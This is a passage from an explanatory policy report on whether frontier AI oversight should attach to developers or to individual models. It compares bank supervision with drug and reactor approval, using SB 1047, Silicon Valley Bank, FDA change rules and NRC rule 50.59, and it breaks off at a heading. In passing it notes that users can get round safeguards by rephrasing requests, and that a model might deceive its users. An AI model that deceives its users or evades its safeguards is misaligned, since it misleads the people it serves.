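# Should Frontier AI Oversight Attach to Developers or to Individual Models?

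## The four points at which a safety rule can attach

Frontier AI oversight is the set of laws, inspections and government reviews that states use to try to prevent serious harm from the most capable artificial intelligence models. Governments can draw on two long-established patterns. Bank supervisors oversee institutions, examining how a bank manages its risks year after year, whatever products it sells. Drug and reactor regulators judge individual medicines and reactors, which a company may not sell or run until the regulator agrees. Lawmakers and scholars disagree about which pattern suits AI, and they usually present the question as a choice between regulating the company and regulating the model. That choice is really four choices, and a law can settle each differently.

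### Models, weights and the software around them

An AI *model* is a program that a developer produces by training it on data instead of writing its instructions by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this works for today's large models. The model is a network of simple processing units in connected layers. The developer feeds it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. These strengths are stored as numbers called *weights*, which anyone who has the file can copy. The first round of training gives the model broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds refine it for particular purposes. The total number of arithmetic operations in training is the model's *training compute*, which engineers count in FLOP. Developing a leading system from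 scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most people use AI models as part of an AI system, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as one or more models together with other components, such as an interface or a content filter. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Two kinds of component matter most for safety. The *scaffold*, also called a harness, is the software that lets a model carry out tasks by giving it tools, memory and prompts, and sometimes by running several copies together. *Safeguards* are the filters, monitoring and access limits that a developer places around a model to prevent harm. Users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

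Each of these layers can change while the others stay the same. Without changing the weights, a developer can connect a new tool, loosen a filter or let the model use more computing time on each answer, and the product may then be able to do things it could not do before.

*Deployment* means putting a system to use. A company can deploy a system externally, through a website or through a programming interface (an API) that lets other companies' software call the model. It can also deploy the system internally, for its own staff and research, often before any public release. Outsiders know little about *internal deployment*. A developer can also publish a model's weights, making it an *open-weight model* that anyone can run and modify. Nobody can recall the model after that, and people who download it can remove its safeguards more easily.

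The word "frontier" is harder to define. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two American policy research centres held in 2023, found two meanings in use. The first covers models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a group that changes as the field advances. The second covers any model above a certain level of risk, which would in time include models far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought the first definition more workable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) turns it into a test: a model or system is at the frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no compute threshold, arguing that the boundary shifts with a system's tools, permissions and operating environment.

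A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near that limit. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists examples of frontier models as of March 2025 from eight companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Less than a year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed newer models from at least five of the eight.

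### Trigger, object, moment and sanction

The drafter of a safety rule has to decide whom it covers, what they must maintain, when officials intervene, and who bears the consequences if something goes wrong.

The *trigger* is the condition that brings a firm or a product under the rule. It can be a fact about a model, such as its training compute; about a company, such as its yearly research spending; or about a use, such as choosing which job applicants to interview. Triggers are very often proxies. A billion-dollar spending threshold, for example, is meant to identify companies whose work might be dangerous, though the spending itself is not.

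The *object of the duty* is what the covered party must keep safe or in order: a product, a process or a whole organisation. It is easy to confuse with the trigger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour triggers based on the company, distinguish the two. They sketch a law that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on building advanced general-purpose models. It could require the developer to publish an up-to-date specification of intended behaviour for every model or system it offers to the public. The firm's spending would then trigger a duty concerning each model. They also describe the reverse, in which a law would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, but would govern matters that no inspection of a model would uncover, such as how the developer guards its algorithmic secrets or screens its staff for potential saboteurs.

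The next choice is the *moment of intervention*, or when officials act. They can act in advance through an *approval gate*, which a product or activity may not pass without a regulator's consent. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers three places where a legislature could set one for frontier AI: before a developer trains a model, before it releases the weights, and before it opens access through an API. Officials can also examine a firm continuously, as bank supervisors do, or wait for harm and then sue or fine. Many regimes combine these approaches. An American nuclear operator needs a construction permit and an operating licence, and then faces inspections for as long as the plant runs.

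The timing of a safety rule is unusually important for AI because a developer cannot always withdraw a model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it the day a problem appears. If the developer has published the weights, a regulator that acts after the harm can still punish the developer, but the model stays in circulation.

The last decision concerns the *sanction*, meaning whom or what the penalty affects. When a regulator refuses or withdraws an approval, only that product is affected. A fine costs the company money. An order that limits what the company may do affects everything it makes, including harmless products. Legislators can also hold individuals responsible, for instance by requiring a senior officer to certify the company's compliance.

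### SB 1047, a bill with mixed answers

California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, shows how much the four answers can differ within a single bill. Both houses passed it in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have tied its duties to the scale of individual models. It defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a cost above $100 million in average market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means adjusting its weights with additional data, produced another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have had to update the compute figures by the start of 2027 and every year after. A company became a "developer" under the bill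 only by training or fine-tuning a model above these thresholds, so even a very rich company with twenty models just below them would have had no developer's duties.

The duties, however, fell on the developer, and only some of them concerned the model.

| When | What the developer had to do | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse; build the capability for a full shutdown; adopt a written safety protocol and name senior staff to enforce it | The company's controls |
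| Before first use outside training and testing, or before release | Assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm; keep the test records; put safeguards in place | The model |
| Every year | Review the protocol; hire an outside auditor (from 2026); send the state a compliance statement with a senior officer's signature | The company's compliance |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the Attorney General | Events involving the model, including theft of its weights |

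SB 1047 barred a developer from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or chemical weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Unlike a drug maker, the developer did not need an official's approval. It assessed the risk itself, drew its own conclusion and sent the Attorney General a statement within 30 days after first using or releasing the model. The bill therefore imposed a duty before release without requiring approval. The duty also covered internal deployment, because the developer had to complete the assessment before using the model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

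The duties also extended beyond the weights. The safety protocol had to describe how the developer tested for the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. The duty therefore covered the scaffold and safeguards, though neither was part of the trigger. But the shutdown capability extended only to copies the developer controlled, which excluded copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

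The sanction was mixed too, since the developer paid a penalty whose maximum depended on what the model had cost to train. The Attorney General could sue the developer, and where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million floor, the maximum would have been about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones, whatever the developer's size, with any damages on top. The bill also directed courts to look through corporate structures that affiliated companies had built to escape liability.

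When Newsom (2024) explained his veto, he objected mainly to the bill's trigger. He wrote that a test of cost and computation would miss smaller, specialised models that might turn out equally dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so held large models to strict standards even for basic functions. He said much less about the duties, and he agreed that California should have safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. A different trigger with much the same duties would have met a good part of his stated objection, though he might still have vetoed the bill.

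### Firm-based, model-based and use-based regulation

Writers on AI policy mostly sort proposals into three types, according to what triggers the rules. *Model-based regulation* applies because of the properties of a particular AI model, such as its training compute. *Firm-based regulation*, also called entity-based regulation in the AI literature, applies because of what an organisation is or does. *Use-based regulation* applies because of the purpose an AI system serves, such as hiring or lending.

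Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of use-based regulation is Texas House Bill 1709, which state legislators were considering until mid-March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments for systems making decisions that could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance or healthcare. The bill applied regardless of a model's size, so it covered simple single-purpose software as well as frontier systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that its definition of "decision" was so broad that it might have covered a firm that merely advertised a job on social media, since the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the post. For frontier AI, they also object that some of the worst risks, such as a model that deceives its users, arise in training,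 and that users are badly placed to detect them.

SB 1047 had a model-based trigger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan treat it as the leading American example of model-based regulation. But an official enforcing it would have spent much of the time on the developer's security, audits and internal controls, work similar to a bank examiner's. Ball and Ramakrishnan count a law that combines a model trigger with firm-wide duties as a hybrid, and as a possible step towards the firm-based law they prefer. A trigger can also combine tests for models and developers. California's successor bill of 2025, SB 53, kept a compute test for models and had a revenue test for "large" developers. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

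The labels are still useful shorthand, but they do not settle the object of the duty, the moment of intervention or the sanction. Whether oversight should attach to developers or to individual models is a separate question at each of the four points, and the answers need not match. Frontier developers are few and fairly stable, while their models change often. What a model can do also depends partly on its scaffold, safeguards and deployment, which the developer can alter after a regulator has examined the model.

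## Bank supervision: overseeing the institution

American bank regulators decide who may open a bank and then examine its soundness and risk management for as long as it operates, but they rarely decide which products it may sell. This continuing examination, called *prudential supervision*, is a highly developed form of firm-based regulation, though it also requires banks to get approval for one kind of model.

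### Charters, holding companies and size

A new bank needs a charter (a licence to operate) from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters national banks. To take insured deposits, it also needs the consent of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Officials look at the founders' capital, managers and business plan. In August 2026 the FDIC split its review into two phases, and it now aims to give a conditional answer within 120 days of a complete application and a final one within the following 12 months (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*). This approval process resembles a drug regulator's, except that officials approve an organisation rather than a product.

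The charter also determines who supervises the bank afterwards. The OCC supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that have joined its system, and the FDIC supervises the other state banks.

Most large banks belong to a parent company. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company needs the Fed's approval to take control of a bank, and the Fed then supervises the whole group, including subsidiaries that are not banks. Otherwise the owners could move risky business into a sister company that no examiner would look at, even though its losses could still cause the bank to fail.

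Banks face closer supervision and more rules as they grow. As the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of Silicon Valley Bank explains, the Fed treats banks with less than $10 billion in assets as community banks and those with between $10 billion and $100 billion as regional banks. The eight American banks whose failure would most threaten the world's financial system have their own supervisory programme. Large banks must also meet extra rules, called enhanced prudential standards, covering areas such as capital, ready cash and stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe recession. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold for these rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, but let the Fed apply them to banks with at least $100 billion. Asset size is a proxy, much as training compute is in AI bills. It identifies the banks whose failure would do the most damage, but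 reveals little about how well they are managed.

### Examiners, ratings and orders

An *examiner* is an official who inspects a firm's records, staff and controls from inside. Most banks receive a full on-site examination every 12 or 18 months, depending mainly on their size and condition. Nearly 200 more banks may qualify for the 18-month interval under a September 2026 rule, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*.

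Regulators examine the largest banks all year round. The OCC has long kept resident teams at the biggest national banks, and some AI policy writers want to place similar teams inside AI developers. The Federal Reserve assigns each large bank a dedicated team, which meets managers, reads internal risk reports and updates its examination plan as the business changes. Staff also run "horizontal" examinations, asking several banks the same questions to compare their answers. Each bank's board and executives still manage it and remain responsible for its decisions.

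Supervisors turn what they learn into ratings. They rate individual banks under CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each from 1, the best, to 5. Large holding companies receive separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A group with poor ratings can lose its "well managed" status, which limits its acquisitions and new activities. A single deficient rating used to be enough to lose that status, but in November 2025 the Fed changed the rule so that a large group can keep it with one rating of "Deficient-1", the milder of the two failing grades.

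Examiners write findings about particular weaknesses. A "matter requiring attention" (MRA) is a problem the bank must fix, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA) is one it must fix urgently. The public normally sees neither, because the Federal Reserve treats them as confidential. Supervisors can then escalate to a memorandum of understanding, which is an informal agreement to fix the problems, and to formal orders, fines and the removal of individual officers.

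A formal order can affect the whole company. In February 2018 the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, because employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The cap constrained every part of the bank, including parts that had nothing to do with the accounts, until the Fed lifted it in June 2025. As a last resort, regulators can close a bank without ending its services, because another bank can usually provide them. The OCC closed United Fidelity Bank of Indiana on 27 November 2026, and Mint's *US regulators shut Indiana-based United Fidelity Bank* (2026) puts the expected cost to the deposit insurance fund at $1.83 billion. Another bank took over the deposits, and most branches were due to reopen the next day.

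### Why most new products need no approval

A bank may generally offer a new kind of loan or account without prior approval, provided the law allows banks to do that sort of business. In its 2017 guidance on new products, the OCC asked managers to assess the risks themselves and to talk to their examiners before departing substantially from the existing business plan. Examiners can criticise the product later if it goes wrong.

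One reason is that the danger of a bank product depends heavily on how much of it the bank holds and how the bank funds it. Silicon Valley Bank had put most of its customers' deposits into bonds, largely ones backed by the US government or its agencies. These are among the safest investments a bank can buy, and any product regulator would have approved them. The bank got into trouble because it held so many long-term bonds while its depositors could withdraw their money at any time, a risk that could be seen only by looking at the whole balance sheet.

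Another reason is that banks hold capital, money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. A bank can therefore withstand losses from a bad product for some time while examiners find the problem. AI developers have no real equivalent, since no financial reserve could reverse the theft of a dangerous model's weights.

Regulators do sometimes require approval before a bank can offer a product. From November 2021, the OCC required national banks to get written consent from their OCC supervisors before storing crypto-assets for customers or doing certain other crypto business. It dropped the requirement in March 2025 and went back to ordinary supervision. Because the bank's supervisors gave the consent, they assessed the bank's controls for handling the product more than the product itself.

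### The models that do need approval

The main exception is the models that banks use to calculate their own capital. A bank "model" is usually a statistical formula that estimates something like a borrower's chance of default, and is much narrower than a frontier AI model.

The exception comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of central banks and supervisors whose standards each country writes into its own law. Under the basic Basel rule, a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and must hold total capital of at least 8 per cent of the result. A $100 million business loan with a weight of 100 per cent requires $8 million. If the bank is allowed to use its own model, and the model gives a weight of 50 per cent, the requirement falls to $4 million. The bank therefore profits from a model that underestimates risk, so the rules require it to get permission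 before using one.

Under the American version of these rules, a large bank first adopts a written plan with its board's approval. It then runs its own calculations alongside the standard ones for at least four consecutive quarters. Supervisors examine the models and the data, controls and independent checks around them before giving written permission. Afterwards the bank must notify its supervisor of any change that materially alters the results, and the supervisor can withdraw permission. The bank must still make the standard calculation and meet the stricter of the two requirements.

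This approval covers the bank's ability to build, check and change models responsibly, as well as the formula itself, and the supervisor accepts that the models will change. Approvals for AI models, which developers update often, could include the same duty to report material changes, though it would be much harder to decide which changes are material.

Supervisors can also check some bank models against actual losses. In 1996 the Basel Committee set out a test for models that estimate, at 99 per cent confidence, the most a bank is likely to lose on its trading in one day. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate model's estimate two or three times. At five, the bank's capital requirement starts to rise, and at ten the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. This method needs frequent outcomes, but large companies and other banks seldom default, so there is little evidence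 for testing models of those losses. In 2017 the Committee stopped banks from using their most flexible models for such lending. The risk that a frontier AI model might help someone cause a rare catastrophe is more like the risk of these defaults than that of daily trading losses.

Banks also use models that need no approval, for purposes such as setting prices and detecting fraud. In 2011 the Fed and the OCC issued joint guidance on them, known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate it by checking its logic, monitoring its performance and comparing its estimates with what happened. Banks were responsible for this work, and examiners checked whether they were doing it.

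The agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and its OCC counterpart keep validation and monitoring as sound practice, but they are expected to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance is not enforceable and that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance is therefore only advice for most models, though a bank must still satisfy its supervisor about the models that set its capital. The new guidance leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. They plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of both.

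### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its parent's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bank's older bonds lost market value and customers began to withdraw money. On 8 March 2023 the parent announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

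The bank had a state charter and belonged to the Fed's system, so the Fed was its main federal supervisor. In its review of 28 April 2023, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and board, and also its own staff for not acting forcefully enough. The staff had noticed problems, and the group had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar firms. Twelve were classed as urgent. Twenty of the 31 concerned governance and controls, many of them information security. Six concerned liquidity, and only one dealt directly with interest-rate risk.

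| Date | What the Fed's supervisors did |
|---|---|
| February to July 2021 | Moved the group into the large-bank programme; the outgoing team rated it satisfactory |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity; considered a lower governance rating but postponed it |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Rated governance "Deficient-1" and began planning a memorandum of understanding |
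| November 2022 | Issued a finding that the bank's interest-rate modelling was unreliable |
| December 2022 | Warned senior Fed staff that liquidity was the group's greatest exposure in a recession |
| 10 March 2023 | Were still drafting the memorandum when the bank closed |

Examiners were late to issue their finding on the bank's modelling. They had seen weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in 2020 and 2021, but had raised them only as advice. In April 2022, after the bank had broken its own limit on that risk, its managers changed the model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay, which removed the breach without reducing the risk. The 2011 guidance was in force at the time. A bank's own validation of its models is no safeguard if its managers want a particular answer and examiners do not press them.

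The Federal Reserve's account of the delay describes several obstacles that reinforced one another. The new team hesitated to contradict a satisfactory rating that colleagues had given only months before. Staff told the reviewers that policymakers expected more evidence than in the past before supervisors acted. Regional officials could issue ratings but in practice sought agreement from the Fed's Board staff in Washington, whose approval they needed for enforcement actions against a bank of this size. The Fed also did not generally require a bank with poor risk management to hold extra capital or cash, so no automatic penalty made up for the slow decisions.

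The size tiers made matters worse. While SVB was in the regional group, the examination time scheduled for it fell by more than 40 per cent from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic, even though the bank was growing quickly. Supervisors avoided preparing it early for large-bank standards because they did not want to seem to apply those standards below the threshold. Once SVB crossed the threshold, it had long transition periods, and its first Fed stress test would not have taken place until 2024. An AI developer can also grow quickly, and a rule that starts at a fixed level of spending or revenue could leave its regulator just as unprepared.

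Officials still disagree about why the supervisors were slow. The 2023 reviewers partly blamed the looser rules and less assertive supervision that followed the 2018 law. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, commissioned a second review from the consulting firm Starling and announced its first results on 18 September 2026 in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (2026). NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Starling blamed a long-standing fear of acting without certainty and confusion over who could decide, and found that the 2018 changes had not caused the delays.

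There are reasons for caution about the second review. The Fed has not released the full report, and Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling had close ties to Randal Quarles, who oversaw the loosening of the rules. Still, supervisors were slow to escalate problems before the 2018 law. The Federal Reserve's 2023 reviewers noted that its inspector general had studied 35 bank failures from 2009 to 2011 and found many cases where examiners saw the main risks but did not force the bank to act in time. And even if the 2018 changes did not slow supervisors down, they did weaken the requirements on the bank. The 2023 reviewers calculated that under the earlier rules, SVB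 would have been about 9 per cent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, which would have forced it to respond.

Regulators have since argued over what examiners should look at. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) thought examiners had drifted into something like management consulting and should use their existing powers on core financial risks. The OCC and FDIC have moved in that direction with their rule of 27 August 2026, in effect from 2 November, which generally limits MRAs to violations of banking law and imprudent conduct that could materially harm a bank's finances (National Law Review, *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs*, 2026). According to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*, the definition of financial harm covers every part of the CAMELS rating except management.

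The rule does not bind the Fed, but SVB illustrates the tradeoff it creates. A narrower test might have removed some of the information-security findings and focused attention on the bonds and deposits. It might also have made it harder to issue the three findings of May 2022 on the board, risk management and internal audit, which were the clearest official warning that the bank could not control its own risks. AI regulators would face a harder version of this choice, because bank examiners can at least check management's claims against the balance sheet, while AI regulators would have no comparable measure of how close a developer is to a serious accident.

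## Drug and reactor approval: judging the product

Drug and reactor regulators start with the product, whereas bank supervisors let a bank offer most new products and then watch how it manages them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates reactors. Each agency approves a detailed description of the product and of how the company will make or operate it. The agency then decides how far the company may depart from that description without asking again.

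### What the FDA approves

A company seeking approval sends the FDA a new drug application (NDA). According to CustomsMobile's *Content and format of an NDA*, a copy of the federal regulation, an NDA for a new chemical generally includes five or six technical sections, data on individual patients, samples of the drug and a proposed label. Approval covers a particular substance, in a particular form and strength, for a stated use. It also fixes the label, which gives doctors instructions and warnings, and the manufacturing process, including the ingredients, quality tests, packaging and factories.

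The stated use matters because the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for that use. Cancer patients may accept side effects that would be intolerable in a headache pill. A company that wants to market an approved drug for a second disease must submit more evidence and get another approval. But doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes (off-label use), so approval restricts what the company can claim much more than what people do with the drug. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of uses, so a regulator copying drug law would have to judge it against either a short list of feared harms or almost anything a user might try.

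### How long drug review takes

The FDA becomes involved well before a company applies for approval. After laboratory and animal tests, the company must submit its plan for human trials, which may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The trials usually start with a small group, to study safety and dosage, and end with large comparisons against a placebo or an existing treatment. They often take years, and the FDA can halt them if participants are in danger.

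Review of the results is shorter. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets out targets that the agency negotiated with drug companies, whose fees help to pay for the reviews. For a drug with a new active substance, the main steps are:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least two months before submission | The company and the FDA agree what a complete application should contain |
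| First 60 days | The FDA decides whether the application is complete enough to review |
| By day 74 | The FDA tells the company about early problems and gives a timetable |
| Around the middle of the review | Staff report any significant concerns to the company |
| Late in the review | The two sides meet; the FDA may also consult a committee of outside experts |
| About 12 months after submission, or eight for a priority drug | The FDA aims to have decided 90 per cent of applications |

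A major new study submitted during the review can add three months. If the FDA turns the application down, the company can correct it and resubmit, and the agency aims to answer within two or six months, depending on the type of resubmission.

The FDA mostly keeps to this timetable. According to its fiscal 2025 report, it had met the target for every decision it had made on that year's applications for new active substances, although many reviews were still under way. The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would keep the same targets, according to the HMP Global Learning Network.

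In June 2025 the FDA began a pilot programme that aimed to review drugs serving "national priorities" in one or two months, closer to the pace of AI releases. In November 2026 the Reuters journalists Wingrove and Abutaleb reported in *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat* that about a dozen of the 22 chosen drugs had won approval, several at least eight months sooner than otherwise, and that the FDA had quietly shelved the programme. The agency told BioSpace that work was continuing (*FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*). Critics had objected that a council of political appointees oversaw the reviews and that the short deadlines endangered patients. The programme did not shorten the clinical trials, so it is weak evidence that a regulator could assess an unfamiliar product from scratch in a month.

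### Licensing a reactor

The owners of most American nuclear plants first obtained a construction permit, based on a preliminary design, and later an operating licence, based on the final design and the nearly finished plant. The hardest questions could therefore come up after the owner had spent billions of dollars. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the owner finished building in the mid-1980s but could not settle a dispute over evacuation plans. The plant received a full-power licence in 1989 but never went into commercial operation.

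That year the NRC added an alternative to the two-step route. A reactor designer can now ask the NRC to certify a standard design without naming a site or a buyer. A power company can then apply for a *combined licence*, which allows it to build and run a reactor at a particular site. If the company uses a certified design, the NRC does not normally reopen the safety questions it settled during certification. It concentrates on the site, the company and any changes the company wants to make to the design. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC must find that the finished plant meets the criteria written into the licence.

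Westinghouse applied for certification of its AP1000 reactor in March 2002 and received it in January 2006. It then asked for changes to the design, which the NRC approved in December 2011. Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 to build two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and got its combined licences in February 2012. The reactors entered commercial service in July 2023 and April 2024. Licensing took nearly four years even with a standard design, though much of that time overlapped with the review of Westinghouse's changes.

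NuScale, which designs small reactors, had moved on from its first design before the NRC finished certifying it. The company applied at the end of 2016, NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in February 2023. By then NuScale had already asked the NRC to approve a more powerful version, which the agency did in May 2025. That same month, President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

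*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that a regulator could follow an AI model through each stage of development, as in drug approval, and require accident-prevention features, as in reactor licensing. One of the approval points it considers, a permit before training, would resemble a reactor's construction permit. But engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its design, while developers often learn what a model can do only by training and testing it. Before training began, a regulator could check computer security and the testing plan, but it would have little basis for judging the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a model's capabilities and tendencies are hardest to determine during training.

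### Changing an approved drug

Drug companies regularly change their manufacturing processes, and reviewing every change in full would leave the FDA little time for other work. The federal regulation *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR) sorts changes by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Examples |
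|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Get FDA approval before distributing the changed drug | A new formula; a new sterilisation method; a change in synthesis that may affect impurities |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA and wait 30 days | Certain packaging changes that do not affect quality; a different design of equipment for some biological products |
| Moderate, but in a category the FDA has designated | Notify the FDA, then distribute at once | A stricter quality test; a stronger warning on the label |
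| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | Replacement equipment of the same design; a longer expiry date based on agreed tests |

The company first judges which row applies, and it must assess the effects of any manufacturing change, even one that seems trivial, before distributing the drug. If the FDA disagrees, it can tell the company during the 30-day wait that the change needs approval. If it later rejects a change already in use, it can order the company to stop distributing the affected drug. The FDA aims to decide within four months on 90 per cent of manufacturing changes that need approval.

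Companies can also reduce delays by submitting a protocol in advance that names a type of manufacturing change and specifies the tests the changed drug must pass. Once the FDA has approved the protocol, it may allow the company to make that type of change with a lighter form of notice. The FDA has then reviewed the method for checking a change before the company makes it, which is similar to how bank supervisors treat updates to approved capital models.

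These rules depend on knowing which changes are dangerous. Manufacturers and the FDA have decades of experience with sterilisation and impurities, and laboratories can compare a tablet made by the new process with one made by the old. AI developers have far less experience of this kind. Anyone writing such a rule for AI today would have to decide whether a new tool or a revised filter belonged in the top row or the bottom one, often without a reliable test.

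### Changing a licensed reactor

The NRC takes a different approach because owners seek changes to reactors that are already running, under licences that can last for decades. Its main rule on such changes, 10 CFR 50.59, lets owners make many of them without permission but sets out when they must ask first.

The owner starts from the plant's safety analysis report, a regularly updated document that describes the plant and analyses the accidents it must withstand. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, as the rule stood in July 2026, the owner needs a licence amendment if a change would affect the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

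- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report analyses, or in its consequences;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction in important safety equipment, or in its consequences;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
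- depart from the calculation methods that support the plant's safety case.

If none of these applies, the owner can go ahead. It must keep a written record of why it needed no amendment and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The same test applies to changes in operating procedures and to experiments outside the report's assumptions.

NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) added the word "minimal" to the rule. Before then, an owner needed approval if a change might increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all, so even very small changes could require it.

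The owner applies the test itself and can get the answer wrong. In 2010 and 2011 Southern California Edison installed new steam generators, the vessels in which heat from the reactor boils water to drive the turbines, at its San Onofre plant. Edison asked the NRC to approve some related changes to its licence but concluded under 50.59 that the new design did not need approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. The manufacturer's computer model had underestimated how fast steam would flow between the tubes. Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that agency inspectors had examined Edison's paperwork in 2009 and missed an opportunity to find its weaknesses.

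A full review might have missed the modelling error too. Still, the case shows why a rule that lets firms classify their own changes needs inspectors who can challenge the classification. The NRC's test might suit AI better than the FDA's table in one respect, because it is based on how a change affects the safety case and does not require a complete list of change types. But it works only if the developer's safety case is detailed enough to compare the change against. For example, "a new type of accident" has a clear meaning when engineers have listed the known types.

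### How both regimes also judge the firm

Both agencies look closely at the company behind the product. An NDA must list every factory involved, and the FDA may inspect them before deciding. If reviewers find that they need to inspect a factory missing from the list, they can extend the deadline by three months. The FDA's next agreement with the industry would let it extend a deadline once while it considers a company's response to problems found in a factory inspection, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

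After approval, every manufacturer must follow good manufacturing practice rules, which cover areas such as staff training, record keeping and the investigation of faulty batches. Federal law treats a drug as adulterated if its factory breaks these rules, even when nobody has found anything wrong with the drug itself. eCFR's *Changes to an approved application* also requires makers of biological products, such as vaccines, to report changes in "responsible personnel".

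The FDA can also penalise a dishonest company across its whole product range. After a scandal in the late 1980s in which generic drug makers bribed officials and submitted false data, the agency adopted a policy that lets it suspend review of a company's applications until it can trust the company's data again.

The NRC goes further, requiring an applicant to show that it has the technical competence to build and run a reactor and can pay for the work. Electric utilities do not have to prove their finances again for an operating licence, because the NRC has assumed that they can recover their costs through the prices they charge. The NRC must consent before anyone transfers a licence to another company, and individual reactor operators need their own licences. The agency has long stationed resident inspectors at each plant, much as the OCC has kept teams inside the largest national banks.

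Both sides of the AI debate can therefore claim nuclear regulation as a precedent. Mark and Scher use it as a model for approving AI products, while Ball and Ramakrishnan cite its permanent inspections, security clearances and operator training as the most demanding form firm-based AI regulation could take.

### The heparin contamination

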